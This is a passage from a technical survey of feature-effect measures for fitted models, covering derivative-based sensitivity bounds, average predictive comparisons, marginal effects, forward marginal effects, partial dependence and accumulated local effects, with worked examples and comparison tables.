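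$$\int_a^b u^2\,dx_j \le \frac{(b-a)^2}{\pi^2}\int_a^b (u')^2\,dx_j.$$

Dividing both sides by $b-a$ turns the integrals into averages over $x_j$. If we then average over the other inputs, the left side is the numerator of the total index and the right side contains $\nu_j$. For a normal input with variance $\sigma_j^2$, the constant $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ becomes $\sigma_j^2$.

The function $f(x) = 3x_1^2 + x_2$, with both inputs independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$, shows how the measures differ. The slope in $x_1$ is $6x_1$, which is negative for half the inputs and positive for the other half. The slope in $x_2$ is always 1.

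| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute slope | 3 | 1 |
| Mean squared slope | 12 | 1 |
| Elementary effects at four levels, mean | 0 | 1 |
| Elementary effects at four levels, mean absolute value | 2 | 1 |
| Elementary effects at four levels, standard deviation | 2 | 0 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Upper bound on the index | 4.29 | 0.36 |

The average slope ranks $x_1$ last, although $x_1$ accounts for 71 per cent of the variance. The other measures of size put it first. (The elementary effects in the table are per unit of the original inputs. Their mean absolute value for $x_1$ is 2 and not 3 because each step crosses the bottom of the parabola, so part of the fall and part of the rise cancel within the step.)

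The upper bound is close to the true value for $x_2$ but useless for $x_1$, since no share can exceed 1. This is typical. In an example with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 3.83 for the most important input, whose total index is 0.79, and a bound of 0.0005 for the least important ones, whose index is 0.0001. A small mean squared slope therefore proves that an input is unimportant, but an unimportant input can also have a large one. For example, in $f(x) = x_2 + 0.1\sin(50x_1)$ with the same input distribution, the mean squared slope is about 12 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, yet the $x_1$ term contributes only 1.5 per cent of the variance.

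The average slope also has a link to the Sobol' index. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, give a lower bound for normal inputs, which combines with the upper bound to give

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2\, w_j^2}{V} \;\le\; S_j^{\text{tot}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_j^2\, \nu_j}{V}.$$

The two bounds differ by $\sigma_j^2/V$ times the variance of the slopes, which is $\nu_j - w_j^2$. They are equal if the slope is the same everywhere. If the slopes average to zero, the lower bound is zero and gives no information about the input's importance. No such lower bound holds for uniform inputs. For example, the function $x^{1000}$ on $[0,1]$ has an average slope of 1 but a variance of only about 0.0005.

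Estimating derivatives by finite differences at $N$ points takes $N(p+1)$ runs. Standard estimates of the total Sobol' indices take the same number, but Kucherenko and Iooss note that they generally need a larger $N$. Reverse-mode differentiation finds all the derivatives at a point with four to six times the computation of one run, however many inputs there are, but it requires the simulation's code, so someone who can only query the function can't use it.

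### Average predictive comparisons

In applied statistics, the function is a fitted regression with uncertain coefficients, and nobody has chosen a grid of inputs. Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, take the steps from the data. Write $u$ for the feature of interest and $v$ for all the others. For a move from $u^{(1)}$ to $u^{(2)}$, the predictive comparison is

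$$\delta_u = \frac{\hat f(u^{(2)}, v) - \hat f(u^{(1)}, v)}{u^{(2)} - u^{(1)}}.$$

The name is deliberately modest, since the quantity describes the model's predictions and need not be a causal effect. To average it, Gelman and Pardoe consider every pair of cases $i$ and $k$. They keep case $i$'s other features, replace its value of $u$ by the value from case $k$, and record the change in prediction. The average predictive comparison is a ratio of weighted sums over all the pairs:

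$$\hat\Delta_u = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k \sum_s w_{ik}\,\big[\hat f_s(u_k, v_i) - \hat f_s(u_i, v_i)\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(u_k - u_i)}{\sum_i \sum_k \sum_s w_{ik}\,|u_k - u_i|}.$$

The sign factor makes every move count as an increase. The index $s$ runs over sets of model parameters simulated to reflect uncertainty about their values. The standard deviation of the estimate across these sets is its standard error. This standard error measures uncertainty about the model, with the inputs held fixed. The confidence interval for the Boston tracts in the first section instead held the model fixed and treated the inputs as a sample.

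The weights keep the moves realistic. A flat with one bedroom rarely has the floor area of a mansion, so a pair of cases should count more when their other features are similar. The default weight is

$$w_{ik} = \frac{1}{1 + (v_i - v_k)^\top \Sigma_v^{-1} (v_i - v_k)},$$

where $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance matrix of the other features. The quadratic term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two cases are relative to the spread and correlation of the features. A pair with identical other features has weight 1, and a pair at distance 3 has weight 0.1. This falls off slowly. With ten other features, the average squared distance between two random cases is 20, so most weights lie between about 1/12 and 1/30 and very unlikely moves still count for something.

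The definition also changes which slopes count most. With only one feature, the slope at a point $t$ enters the sum whenever the two values in a pair lie on opposite sides of $t$, which happens most often when $t$ is near the median. For the skewed feature of the previous section, with $f(x) = x^2$, the average predictive comparison is 7, compared with 6 for the average slope, 5 for the density-weighted average and 8 for the least-squares slope. All four are reasonable summaries of the same curve, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

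Gelman and Pardoe's example concerns 8,446 people convicted of felonies in 39 large US counties in May 1998. The outcome is whether the person went to prison, as opposed to jail or a sentence without custody. The model is a logistic regression with 12 features of the person and the case, six of the county, interactions between them, and coefficients that vary by county. The coefficients are on the log-odds scale and nearly impossible to interpret one at a time. On the probability scale, a charge of murder, rape or robbery adds 0.36 (standard error 0.02) compared with a similar case involving a weapons, driving or public-order offence. Drug trafficking adds 0.21, assault 0.19, burglary or theft 0.14 and drug possession 0.05.

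Features can rank differently on the two scales. Detention after the charge has a larger main coefficient than an earlier stay in state prison (1.9 against 1.7), but a smaller average effect on the probability (0.23 against 0.29). The probability also depends on interactions with county features and the S-shape of the logistic curve, which the main coefficient leaves out.

County is a feature with 39 unordered values, so a change of county has no natural direction. For such features, Gelman and Pardoe take the root mean square of the changes. By this measure, moving an otherwise identical case to a different county changes the probability of prison by 0.32, almost as much as the most serious charge does.

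They also fitted two simpler models, one in which only the baseline varied by county and one that ignored counties altogether. The coefficients mean different things in the three models, but the average predictive comparisons are on the same scale. The effects of individual-level features were very similar in all three. In the model that ignored counties, the effects of county-level features were mostly smaller, and the effect of unemployment changed sign. The standard errors of these effects were also smaller, but this was misleading because that model fits the data poorly.

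### Marginal effects in statistical software

Most applied researchers encounter these averages as the output of a software command. Packages for R, Python and Julia followed the pattern of Stata's *margins* command, which Bartus first wrote in 2005. These tools offer three kinds of marginal effect. The average marginal effect is the average over the sample. The marginal effect at the means is the effect for the artificial average case from the first section. The marginal effect at representative values is the effect for one or more cases that the researcher chooses.

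Suppose a model predicts disease risk with the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = (\text{age} - 70)/10 + \text{smoker}$, and the sample has equal numbers of people aged 30, 50, 70 and 90. Changing everyone from non-smoker to smoker raises the predicted risk by 2.9 percentage points at 30, 15.0 at 50, 23.1 at 70 and 7.2 at 90. The average marginal effect is 12.1 points. At the mean age of 60, the effect is 23.1 points, but nobody in the sample is 60. For a doctor with a 30-year-old patient, the useful number is the effect at age 30, which is 2.9 points.

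The effect at the means can also be too small. Gelman and Pardoe give a logistic example in which the mean case lies on the flat part of the curve and has an effect of 0.03, while the average effect over the data is 0.11. Means are especially awkward for yes/no features, because no person can have a value of 0.4 for smoking.

In a linear model with interactions, the average effect equals the effect at the mean case. If the model contains $x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is a linear function of $x_2$, so its average equals its value at the average $x_2$. The slope still differs at other values of $x_2$.

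According to *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl*, researchers increasingly average the effects over the sample instead of computing the effect for the mean case, because there may be no typical case. Averaging takes more computation because it requires an effect for every case, and slow software has pushed some researchers towards the mean case or a subsample. On a dataset of 500,000 cases, the R package ran out of memory while computing the average effects and their standard errors, but the new Julia package finished.

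The standard errors usually come from the delta method. The software computes the derivative of the average effect with respect to each coefficient, collects these derivatives in a vector $g$, and estimates the variance as $g^\top \Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coefficients. If the model's formula is right, this accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. Boosted trees have no short list of coefficients with a covariance matrix, so the method does not apply to them.

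### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues wanted to bring marginal effects to models without a formula, and they published the final version of their proposal in 2024. They define the forward marginal effect as the undivided change in prediction when a set $S$ of features moves by a vector of steps $h_S$. If $\tilde x$ is the input after the move, with the features outside $S$ unchanged, then

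$$\mathrm{FME}_{x,h_S} = \hat f(\tilde x) - \hat f(x).$$

Their main objection to derivatives, as the first section explained, is that people misread a tangent as the effect of a whole step. Gelman and Pardoe had made a similar point with a logistic curve on which a one-unit move raises the probability by about 0.2, twice what the tangent at the starting point implies. For a smooth function and a step of size $h$, the error is roughly $\tfrac12 h^2$ times the second derivative, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. Someone who only wants the effect of a very small change can safely use a derivative.

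The other objection, that a tree's derivative is zero almost everywhere, is harder to answer, as the one-split tree in the first section showed. Scholbeck and colleagues add that the variance of the forward effects can indicate what fraction of the inputs crossed a split.

Moving several features at once can change the prediction by a different amount than the sum of the separate moves. If $\hat f(x) = x_1x_2$ and both features start at 1, raising either one by 1 adds 1 to the prediction, but raising both adds 3, and the extra 1 is the interaction. Terms of the model that involve only the unmoved features cancel in the subtraction, whatever their form. The definition also covers moving numeric and categorical features together, such as a longer hospital stay with a change of drug. The forward effect is a single number however many features move, whereas a plot can show the effect of only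 one or two at a time.

A forward difference gives the change at the end of the step and no information about the path. A patient's predicted risk might rise by 5 points over ten years because it rises steadily, or because it jumps in the last year. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the step, so that the path is $\gamma(t) = (x_S + t\,h_S,\, x_{-S})$, and draw the straight line between the predictions at the two ends. Then

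$$\mathrm{NLM}_{x,h_S} = 1 - \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \Big(\hat f(\gamma(t)) - \big[\hat f(x) + t\cdot \mathrm{FME}_{x,h_S}\big]\Big)^2 dt}{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \Big(\hat f(\gamma(t)) - \bar f\Big)^2 dt}, \qquad \bar f = \int_0^1 \hat f(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

This is the $R^2$ of regression, applied to a path instead of a dataset. The numerator measures how far the predictions are from the straight line, and the denominator measures how far they are from their own mean. A value of 1 means the path is straight, so half the step gives half the effect. When the value is negative, the mean fits the path better than the line does.

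For $\hat f(x) = x^2$ and a step from −0.5 to 0.5, the forward effect is 0 and the measure is −5, which correctly indicates that the prediction changed within the step. For the first section's step from 0.5 to 1.5, where the effect was 2, the measure is 0.90, which just passes the strict threshold of 0.9 that Scholbeck and colleagues use for an approximately linear effect. Yet the first half of this step changes the prediction by 0.75, whereas a straight line would give 1. A user who needs accurate effects for smaller steps should compute them directly, with one more query for each.

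The measure is less helpful on trees. If the step crosses no split, both integrals are zero and the ratio is undefined. If it crosses one split, the measure is 0.67 when the split lies halfway along the step and −1.7 when it lies a tenth of the way along, although the prediction makes the same single jump in both cases. Löwe and colleagues also point out that when several features change, the path moves them all in proportion, so a value near 1 does not cover a change that moves one feature fully and another only halfway.

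### Averages within subgroups

Scholbeck and colleagues object to averaging widely differing effects over the whole population and prefer to average within subgroups of inputs that have similar effects. To find the subgroups, they compute the forward effect for every input and fit a regression tree with these effects as the outcomes. The algorithm splits the inputs at the feature and cut point that best separate large effects from small ones, and may then split each part again. Each final group is a region that a person can describe, such as wines with at most 11.4 per cent alcohol, and the average effect within it is a conditional average marginal effect.

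Their simplest simulation has one feature, uniform on $[-5,5]$, and a known function that equals $x$ below zero and $5\sin(2x)$ above it. The step is 2. At $x=-3$ the effect is 2, and the function is a straight line over the step. At $x=1$ the effect is −5.9, but the function falls to −5 and partly recovers within the step, which the non-linearity measure detects. The tree divides the feature's range into intervals within which the effects are similar. They then add noise to the data and fit a support vector machine, a model that predicts with a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on training cases. Its predictions are slightly curved where the true function is straight, and this curvature carries over to the effects.

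A standard test problem with ten features, all uniform on $[0,1]$, gives a numerical check. The true function is

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$

and the other five features have no effect. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 cases without noise and moved each feature by 0.1. The true average effects of $x_4$ and $x_5$ are 1 and 0.5, and the estimates were 0.92 and 0.46. For $x_6$, which has no effect, the estimate was about zero. The two shortfalls of 8 per cent cannot come from sampling the inputs, because the true effect is the same at every input. They come from the fitted model, and they show a plug-in bias even with noiseless data.

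In the same function, the positive and negative effects of $x_3$ cancel in the average, much as those of $x_1$ do in the earlier example. For a step of 0.1, the true effects of $x_3$ range from −1.8 to 2.2 and average 0.2, less than half the average effect of $x_5$. Their mean absolute value is 1.0, the same as for $x_4$.

The applied example uses 4,898 Portuguese white wines, which tasters had scored for quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The model is again a support vector machine. Raising a wine's pH by 0.3 has an average effect of about zero on the predicted score. A tree with a single split divides the wines by alcohol content, and the average effect is +0.12 for wines with at most 11.4 per cent alcohol and −0.39 for stronger wines. Refitting the tree on 500 random subsets, each with 63.2 per cent of the data, gave the same split every time. This is good evidence that the split is stable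 for this fitted model, but weaker evidence about wine, because the model itself was not refitted and a different model might have learned a different interaction.

The average effect of alcohol on the predicted score was also small, about 0.06, although the effect for one wine with 10.7 per cent alcohol was substantial. The effects of raising pH, alcohol and potassium sulphate together formed several separate clusters, and the average effect was again negligible.

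### The uses of a single average

From examples like these, Scholbeck and colleagues conclude that a single global number should not be used to summarise a feature's effect on a non-linear model. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that an average near zero does not show that a feature has no effect, and that an average of any size can be a poor guide to an individual case. For example, the average for all wines may mislead a winemaker with a strong wine.

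For some questions, though, the global average is the exact answer. Suppose a regulation raised the pH of every wine by 0.3, and someone wanted to know how the mean predicted score would change. The answer is the average effect, which is about zero because the changes for weak and strong wines cancel in the mean. Gelman and Pardoe give the effect of a policy on a group of people as a natural use of a population average. Their comparison of three sentencing models also used averages, because it needed one number per feature on a common scale. Subgroups would have made the comparison harder, because a separate tree for each model could have split the cases differently.

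Subgroup averages still hide some of the variation in slopes. In the example $f(x) = 3x_1^2 + x_2$, a split at $x_1 = 0$ replaces the average slope of 0 with averages of −3 and 3, but the slopes within each half still range from 0 to 6 in size. More splits reduce the variation within groups but leave fewer inputs in each, and Löwe and colleagues warn that the trees can change a lot when the data change slightly. Small groups are a bigger problem when the target is the regression function rather than the fitted model, because each group's average then needs its own correction for plug-in bias, estimated from less data.

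A safeguard that takes less computation is to report the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation alongside the average, as engineers do with elementary effects. All three come from the same queries. For the wines, an average of zero with a mean absolute effect well above zero would have shown that the effects cancel, and one could then have fitted a tree to look for the reason.

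## Effect curves of fitted models, from 2001

An effect curve shows where predictions rise, level off or fall across a feature's whole range, whereas a forward marginal effect describes only one step from each input's current value. Jerome Friedman introduced the best-known kind of effect curve, the partial dependence curve, in the 2001 paper that also introduced gradient boosting, the method used to train boosted trees.

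### Partial dependence and individual curves

The partial dependence curve of feature $j$ gives the average prediction when every input has the same value $t$ for that feature:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(t, X_{-j})\big].$$

To estimate a feature's partial dependence curve, the user picks a grid of $K$ values for the feature, for instance one to five bedrooms. For each value, the user sets the feature to that value in all $n$ rows of the data, queries the model on every row and averages the predictions. This takes $Kn$ queries.

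The same queries also give an individual curve for each input, $\hat f(t, x_{-j}^{(i)})$, which shows how the prediction for that input changes with $t$. The partial dependence curve is the mean of these curves. If the feature does not interact with the others, the individual curves are parallel and their mean has the same shape. If it does interact, the mean can mislead. For $\hat f(x) = x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ spread evenly around zero, each individual curve for $x_1$ is a line with slope $x_2$, but their mean is flat. A flat partial dependence curve can therefore mean either that the feature has no effect or that opposite effects cancel, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*.

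### Extrapolation

Overwriting a feature can create combinations of values that do not occur in the data. Apley demonstrates this with 200 cases in which two features, both ranging from about 0 to 1, are nearly equal. Real cases with $x_1 = 0.3$ have $x_2$ between roughly 0.15 and 0.45, but the partial dependence at 0.3 also averages over predictions for $x_2 = 0.9$. The model has no data there, so its predictions depend on how its type of function extrapolates.

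The true outcome in the example is $x_1 + x_2^2$. Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves, which greatly overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large. This made the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ much too high at its lower end. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained a small neural network on each of 50 fresh datasets. The networks explained about 97 per cent of the variance in cross-validation, which is as much as the noise allows, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because test cases come from the same narrow band as the training cases.

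An older alternative, the marginal plot, averages predictions only over the cases whose feature value is close to $t$. It avoids the empty corners but mixes the effects of correlated features. In the example, cases with a higher $x_1$ also have a higher $x_2$, so the marginal plot for $x_1$ follows roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution, which Apley and Jingyu Zhu published in its final form in 2020, is to take differences before averaging. The accumulated local effects curve adds up the average slopes of the cases at each value of the feature:

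$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(t) = \int_{t_0}^{t} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(X)\,\Big|\, X_j = u\right] du \;-\; c.$$

Here $t_0$ lies near the bottom of the feature's range, and the constant $c$ gives the curve a mean of zero. The estimate uses finite differences, so it also works for trees:

1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, so that each contains about $n/K$ cases.
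2. For each case, query the model with the feature at the upper edge of its interval and again at the lower edge, leaving the other features alone, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains $t$, and subtract the constant.

If $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$, and $k(t)$ is the interval that contains $t$, the estimate is

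$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(t)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval } k} \Big[\hat f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big] - c.$$

Each case moves at most the width of its interval, so the model mostly predicts for inputs similar to its training data. Subtracting the predictions at the interval's two edges also removes the effect of the correlated feature. For $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same at both edges and cancels, leaving a straight line of slope 1 for $x_1$. In Apley's experiments, the estimated curves were close to the true ones for the tree and all 50 neural networks.

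Computing accumulated local effects takes $2n$ queries regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence with 50 grid values takes $50n$. Apley timed both on a boosted-tree model of income for 30,162 people in US census data. An accumulated local effects curve took about 9 seconds, and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical on this dataset, so correlated features do not always visibly distort partial dependence.

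### The average slope of a curve

The slope of the accumulated local effects curve at $t$ is the average partial effect among inputs with $X_j = t$. Averaging these slopes over the distribution of the feature gives the average over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ALE}_j'(X_j)\big] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(X)\,\Big|\,X_j\right]\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right].$$

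The average slope of this curve always equals the average partial effect. Similarly, if we divide the estimated curve's rise in each interval by the interval's width and average the results, weighted by each interval's share of the cases, we get the mean over all cases of a finite difference divided by its step, the interval width. For the one-split tree in the first section, this gives the correct answer, 1, for any number of equal intervals. Very narrow intervals cause the same trouble as very small steps, because few cases fall in an interval that contains a split.

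The partial dependence curve also has an average slope, but it pairs each value of the feature with other features drawn independently:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{PD}_j'(X_j)\big] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}\big(X_j, X'_{-j}\big)\right],$$

where $X'_{-j}$ has the same distribution as $X_{-j}$ but is independent of $X_j$. This equals the average partial effect if the feature really is independent of the others. It also does so if the feature does not interact with them, because the slope is then the same whatever values the others take.

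Klyne and Shah write in their introduction that the average partial effect is also the average slope of the partial dependence plot. That is true in these two cases but not in general. Suppose $f(x,z) = x^2z$, where $x$ and $z$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8. The slope in $x$ is $2xz$, so the average partial effect is $2\,\mathbb{E}[XZ] = 1.6$. The partial dependence at $x$ is $x^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$, which is zero everywhere, so its average slope is zero however the average is weighted. The mean of $z$ given $x$ is $0.8x$, which determines the other two curves.

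| Curve for $x$ | Formula, up to a constant | Slope at $x$ | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $0$ | $0$ | 0 |
| Marginal plot | $0.8x^3$ | $2.4x^2$ | 2.4 |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.53x^3$ | $1.6x^2$ | 1.6 |

The marginal plot is too steep because it includes the change in $z$ that accompanies a change in $x$. Klyne and Shah's estimator does not rely on the remark, so their results are unaffected. The remark does hold for the individual curves if we take each curve's slope at that case's own value of the feature, because the mean of those slopes is the average partial effect by definition.

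The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For $f(x,z) = xz$, the slope in $x$ is $z$, and its average is $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ however strongly $x$ and $z$ are correlated. The two averages can differ only if the slope depends on $x$ and $z$ jointly, as $2xz$ does.

A partial dependence slope of 0 is correct here, because partial dependence describes setting everyone's $x$ to the same value, and setting it to 1 instead of 0 would not change the average of $x^2z$. The average partial effect describes a small increase in everyone's $x$ from its current value. Adding 0.1 to everyone's $x$ would raise the average by 0.16.

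The accumulated local effects curve is also easy to misread. For a single person, $x^2z$ is a parabola in $x$, yet the curve is a rising cubic, because it joins the slopes of people with low $x$, who mostly have negative $z$, to the slopes of people with high $x$, who mostly have positive $z$. No individual's prediction follows the whole curve. Nor can a reader estimate the average slope by drawing a straight line between two points on the curve. Between $-2$ and $2$ the line rises by 2.13 per unit, and between $-3$ and $3$ by 4.8. The average slope is 1.6, which requires weighting the slope at each $x$ by the share of people there.

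Statisticians disagree about whether partial dependence or accumulated local effects gives the better summary. In Apley's example, $x_1x_2$ with correlated standard normal features, the partial dependence of $x_1$ is flat, while the accumulated local effects curve is $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. (Apley's 2016 text gives twice this value, but the factor of one half follows from the definition.) Apley thinks the choice matters little in practice, because nobody should interpret the effect of one feature alone when it has a strong interaction. Xin and colleagues cite Ulrike Grömping's argument that partial dependence is conceptually sounder. One point in its favour is that it recovers a function of $x_j$ up to a constant factor when the model multiplies that function by a function of the other features, even if the features are correlated. In the example $x^2z$, however,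 that factor is zero.

### Four sources of error

All these formulas assume that the user wants to describe the fitted model. If the target is the regression function, the estimated curve also contains the model's errors. Heiß and colleagues, whose variance figures appeared in the first section, split the expected squared error at each point of a curve into

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

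Model bias is the systematic error of the fitted model, averaged over the points where the method queries it. For partial dependence, these include points in regions without data. Estimation bias comes from the way the curve is computed. It is zero for partial dependence on held-out data, and for accumulated local effects it comes from coarse or empty intervals. As in the first section, model variance comes from retraining the model, and estimation variance from averaging over a finite set of cases. For accumulated local effects, the estimation variance depends on the number of cases in each interval, so it is closer to $K/n$ than to the $1/n$ of partial dependence. The estimation variance of both methods is zero when the feature has no interactions, provided the partial dependence curve is centred.

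Users have long disagreed about whether to compute the curves on training data or on held-out data. To compare the options, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known functions, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases. They fitted well-tuned and deliberately overfitted versions of two models: boosted trees and an additive model, which sums smooth functions of single features and of pairs of features. They computed the curves on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models and averages their curves, each computed on cases its model was not trained on. They repeated every combination 30 times.

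The table gives the mean squared errors for $x_1$ with 1,250 cases and well-tuned models. The true function is $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Each error is measured against the true curve of the same kind.

| Model and curve | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, partial dependence | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
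| Additive model, accumulated local effects | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Boosted trees, partial dependence | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Boosted trees, accumulated local effects | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

Any bias from using the training data was negligible in practice, even for overfitted models, although held-out data are cleaner in theory. Sample size mattered more. Accumulated local effects did much worse on held-out data because a fifth of 1,250 cases is only 250, which leaves two or three cases per interval when spread over 100 grid points. Cross-validation generally had the lowest variance and helped most with overfitted models. In one such case, the variance of the accumulated local effects curve was 4.66 on held-out data, 1.02 on training data and 0.66 with cross-validation.

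The type of model made a much larger difference than the choice of data. The true partial dependence curve is a straight line of slope 1, and the boosted trees' estimate of it had a mean squared error of about 0.3, nearly all of it bias. Eight times as much data reduced the held-out error only to 0.180, while the error for accumulated local effects fell from 0.047 to 0.005. The likely cause is extrapolation, since with a correlation of 0.9 many queries fall where there are no training cases. The additive model has the right form to extrapolate smoothly into those regions, but trees predict constants there.

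The study covers only a few features and two types of model, and it measures errors in the curves, not their slopes. A curve can be close to the truth while its slope is wrong, as with the rippled model $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ in the first section. So the finding that training data are safe to use may not hold for average partial effects.

### Choosing where to query

Accumulated local effects still extrapolate when the intervals are wide. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, treat the choice of query points as a problem in experimental design. They keep the intervals but replace the two queries per case with the $2^p$ corners of a small box of width $\delta$ centred on the case. Fitting a linear regression to the predictions at the corners gives a slope for each feature, equal to the average prediction on the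 box's upper face minus the average on its lower face, divided by $\delta$. The corners are the D-optimal design for a linear function, meaning that they minimize the joint uncertainty of the fitted coefficients for a box of that size. As the intervals and boxes shrink, the method converges to the same curve as accumulated local effects.

The tests used nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the most similar training cases and extrapolate poorly. The errors below are root-mean-squared errors averaged over features and 100 repetitions. In the dependent setting, each of the other features equals the first plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its correlation with the first is about 0.99.

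| True function and features | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects | Box design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2^2$ and an unused feature, independent | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| The same, dependent | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Four features, one with no effect in the lower half of its range, independent | 0.093 | 0.293 | 0.264 |
| The same, dependent | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.206 |
| Eight features with wave-shaped effects, independent | 0.201 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
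| The same, dependent | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.222 |

The box design beat accumulated local effects in every row, usually by a modest margin. Partial dependence was best when the features were independent, and it stayed slightly ahead on the four-feature function when they were dependent. All of these functions are additive, so the two kinds of curve have the same target. Chang and Chang say that no reliable benchmark exists for functions with interactions, where the choice of curve matters most.

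The box design's advantage over accumulated local effects was largest with wide intervals. Another test used a known function that changes sharply when the values of two correlated features diverge. With five intervals, the error was 10.0 for accumulated local effects and 1.6 for the box design, but with 40 intervals both had an error of about 5.0. A variant called DALE, which uses the exact derivative at each case, did as well as the box design in this test. But on nearest-neighbour models with independent features, DALE's error for the first function in the table was 0.195, almost exactly the error of a flat line. This is because the derivative of a nearest-neighbour model is zero nearly everywhere.

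The method needs many queries because one box covers all features. Eight features take 256 queries per case, one for each corner of the box, compared with 16 for eight accumulated local effects curves. With 20 features, the box has about a million corners. Chang and Chang describe accumulated local effects as a competitive choice that needs less computation when the model is not sensitive to unusual inputs.

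### Importance from curves

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) measures the importance of a feature's main effect by the variance of the feature's effect curve. For the previous section's example $3x_1^2 + x_2$, the variances are 0.80 for $x_1$ and 0.33 for $x_2$, in the same ratio as the total Sobol' indices.

The variance of an average curve misses effects that cancel, so a second measure captures a feature's total effect. It joins single differences from neighbouring intervals end to end to form many curves, rather than averaging the differences within each interval, and takes the variance over all the curves. If the feature has no interactions, all the curves are the same and the total effect equals the main effect. One version joins differences of the same rank. Another joins differences from cases whose other features are similar, which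 works better for trees because ranking turns random bumps in the model into apparent interactions. In a random forest, the ranked version gave an unused feature a score of 0.21, and the version based on similar cases gave it 0.04.

In a test with 10,000 cases, three types of model had nearly the same accuracy. By design, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were more important than $x_3$, which was strongly correlated with $x_2$. The similar-case scores ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ for all three models. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ in the random forest. Shuffling creates the same kind of unrealistic inputs as partial dependence. The similar-case scores took 2 to 3 seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles.

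The gap between main and total effects shows where to look for interactions. In a model of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., the working-day feature had a main effect of 0.09 and a total effect of 0.56, the second largest of ten features. Its strongest interaction was with the hour. Rentals peaked at the morning and evening rush hours only on working days.

### Regional curves

When effects differ this much, a single curve describes individual cases poorly. Regional methods, such as REPID and GADGET (both cited by Heiß and colleagues), split the inputs into groups whose individual curves have similar shapes, then draw one curve for each group. In the bike model, splitting by type of day would give one curve with rush-hour peaks and one without.

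The subgroup averages of the previous section also split the inputs, but they give each group a single number for a single step. For $x^2z$, splitting at $z = 0$ gives the partial dependence curves $0.80x^2$ for positive $z$ and $-0.80x^2$ for negative $z$, two opposite shapes that cancel in the flat overall curve. The average partial effect is 1.6 in both groups, so subgroup averages would not show this difference. The averages match because $x$ mostly has the same sign as $z$, which puts most people in each group on the rising side of their parabola.

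Splitting also brings the partial dependence slope closer to the average partial effect. Within each half, the slope averages 1.02, compared with 0 for the whole population. Finer splits bring it closer to 1.6, because $z$ varies less within each group, so the average includes fewer unrealistic combinations of $x$ and $z$. But each group then has fewer cases, and the results of Heiß and colleagues suggest that this would harm accumulated local effects most.

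### Misleading curves

An effect curve depends on both the model and the data it is averaged over. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If $x_2$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the partial dependence of $x_1$ is 0.5 everywhere. If $x_2$ is uniform between $-1$ and $3$, it is 0.25 for negative $x_1$ and 0.75 for positive $x_1$.

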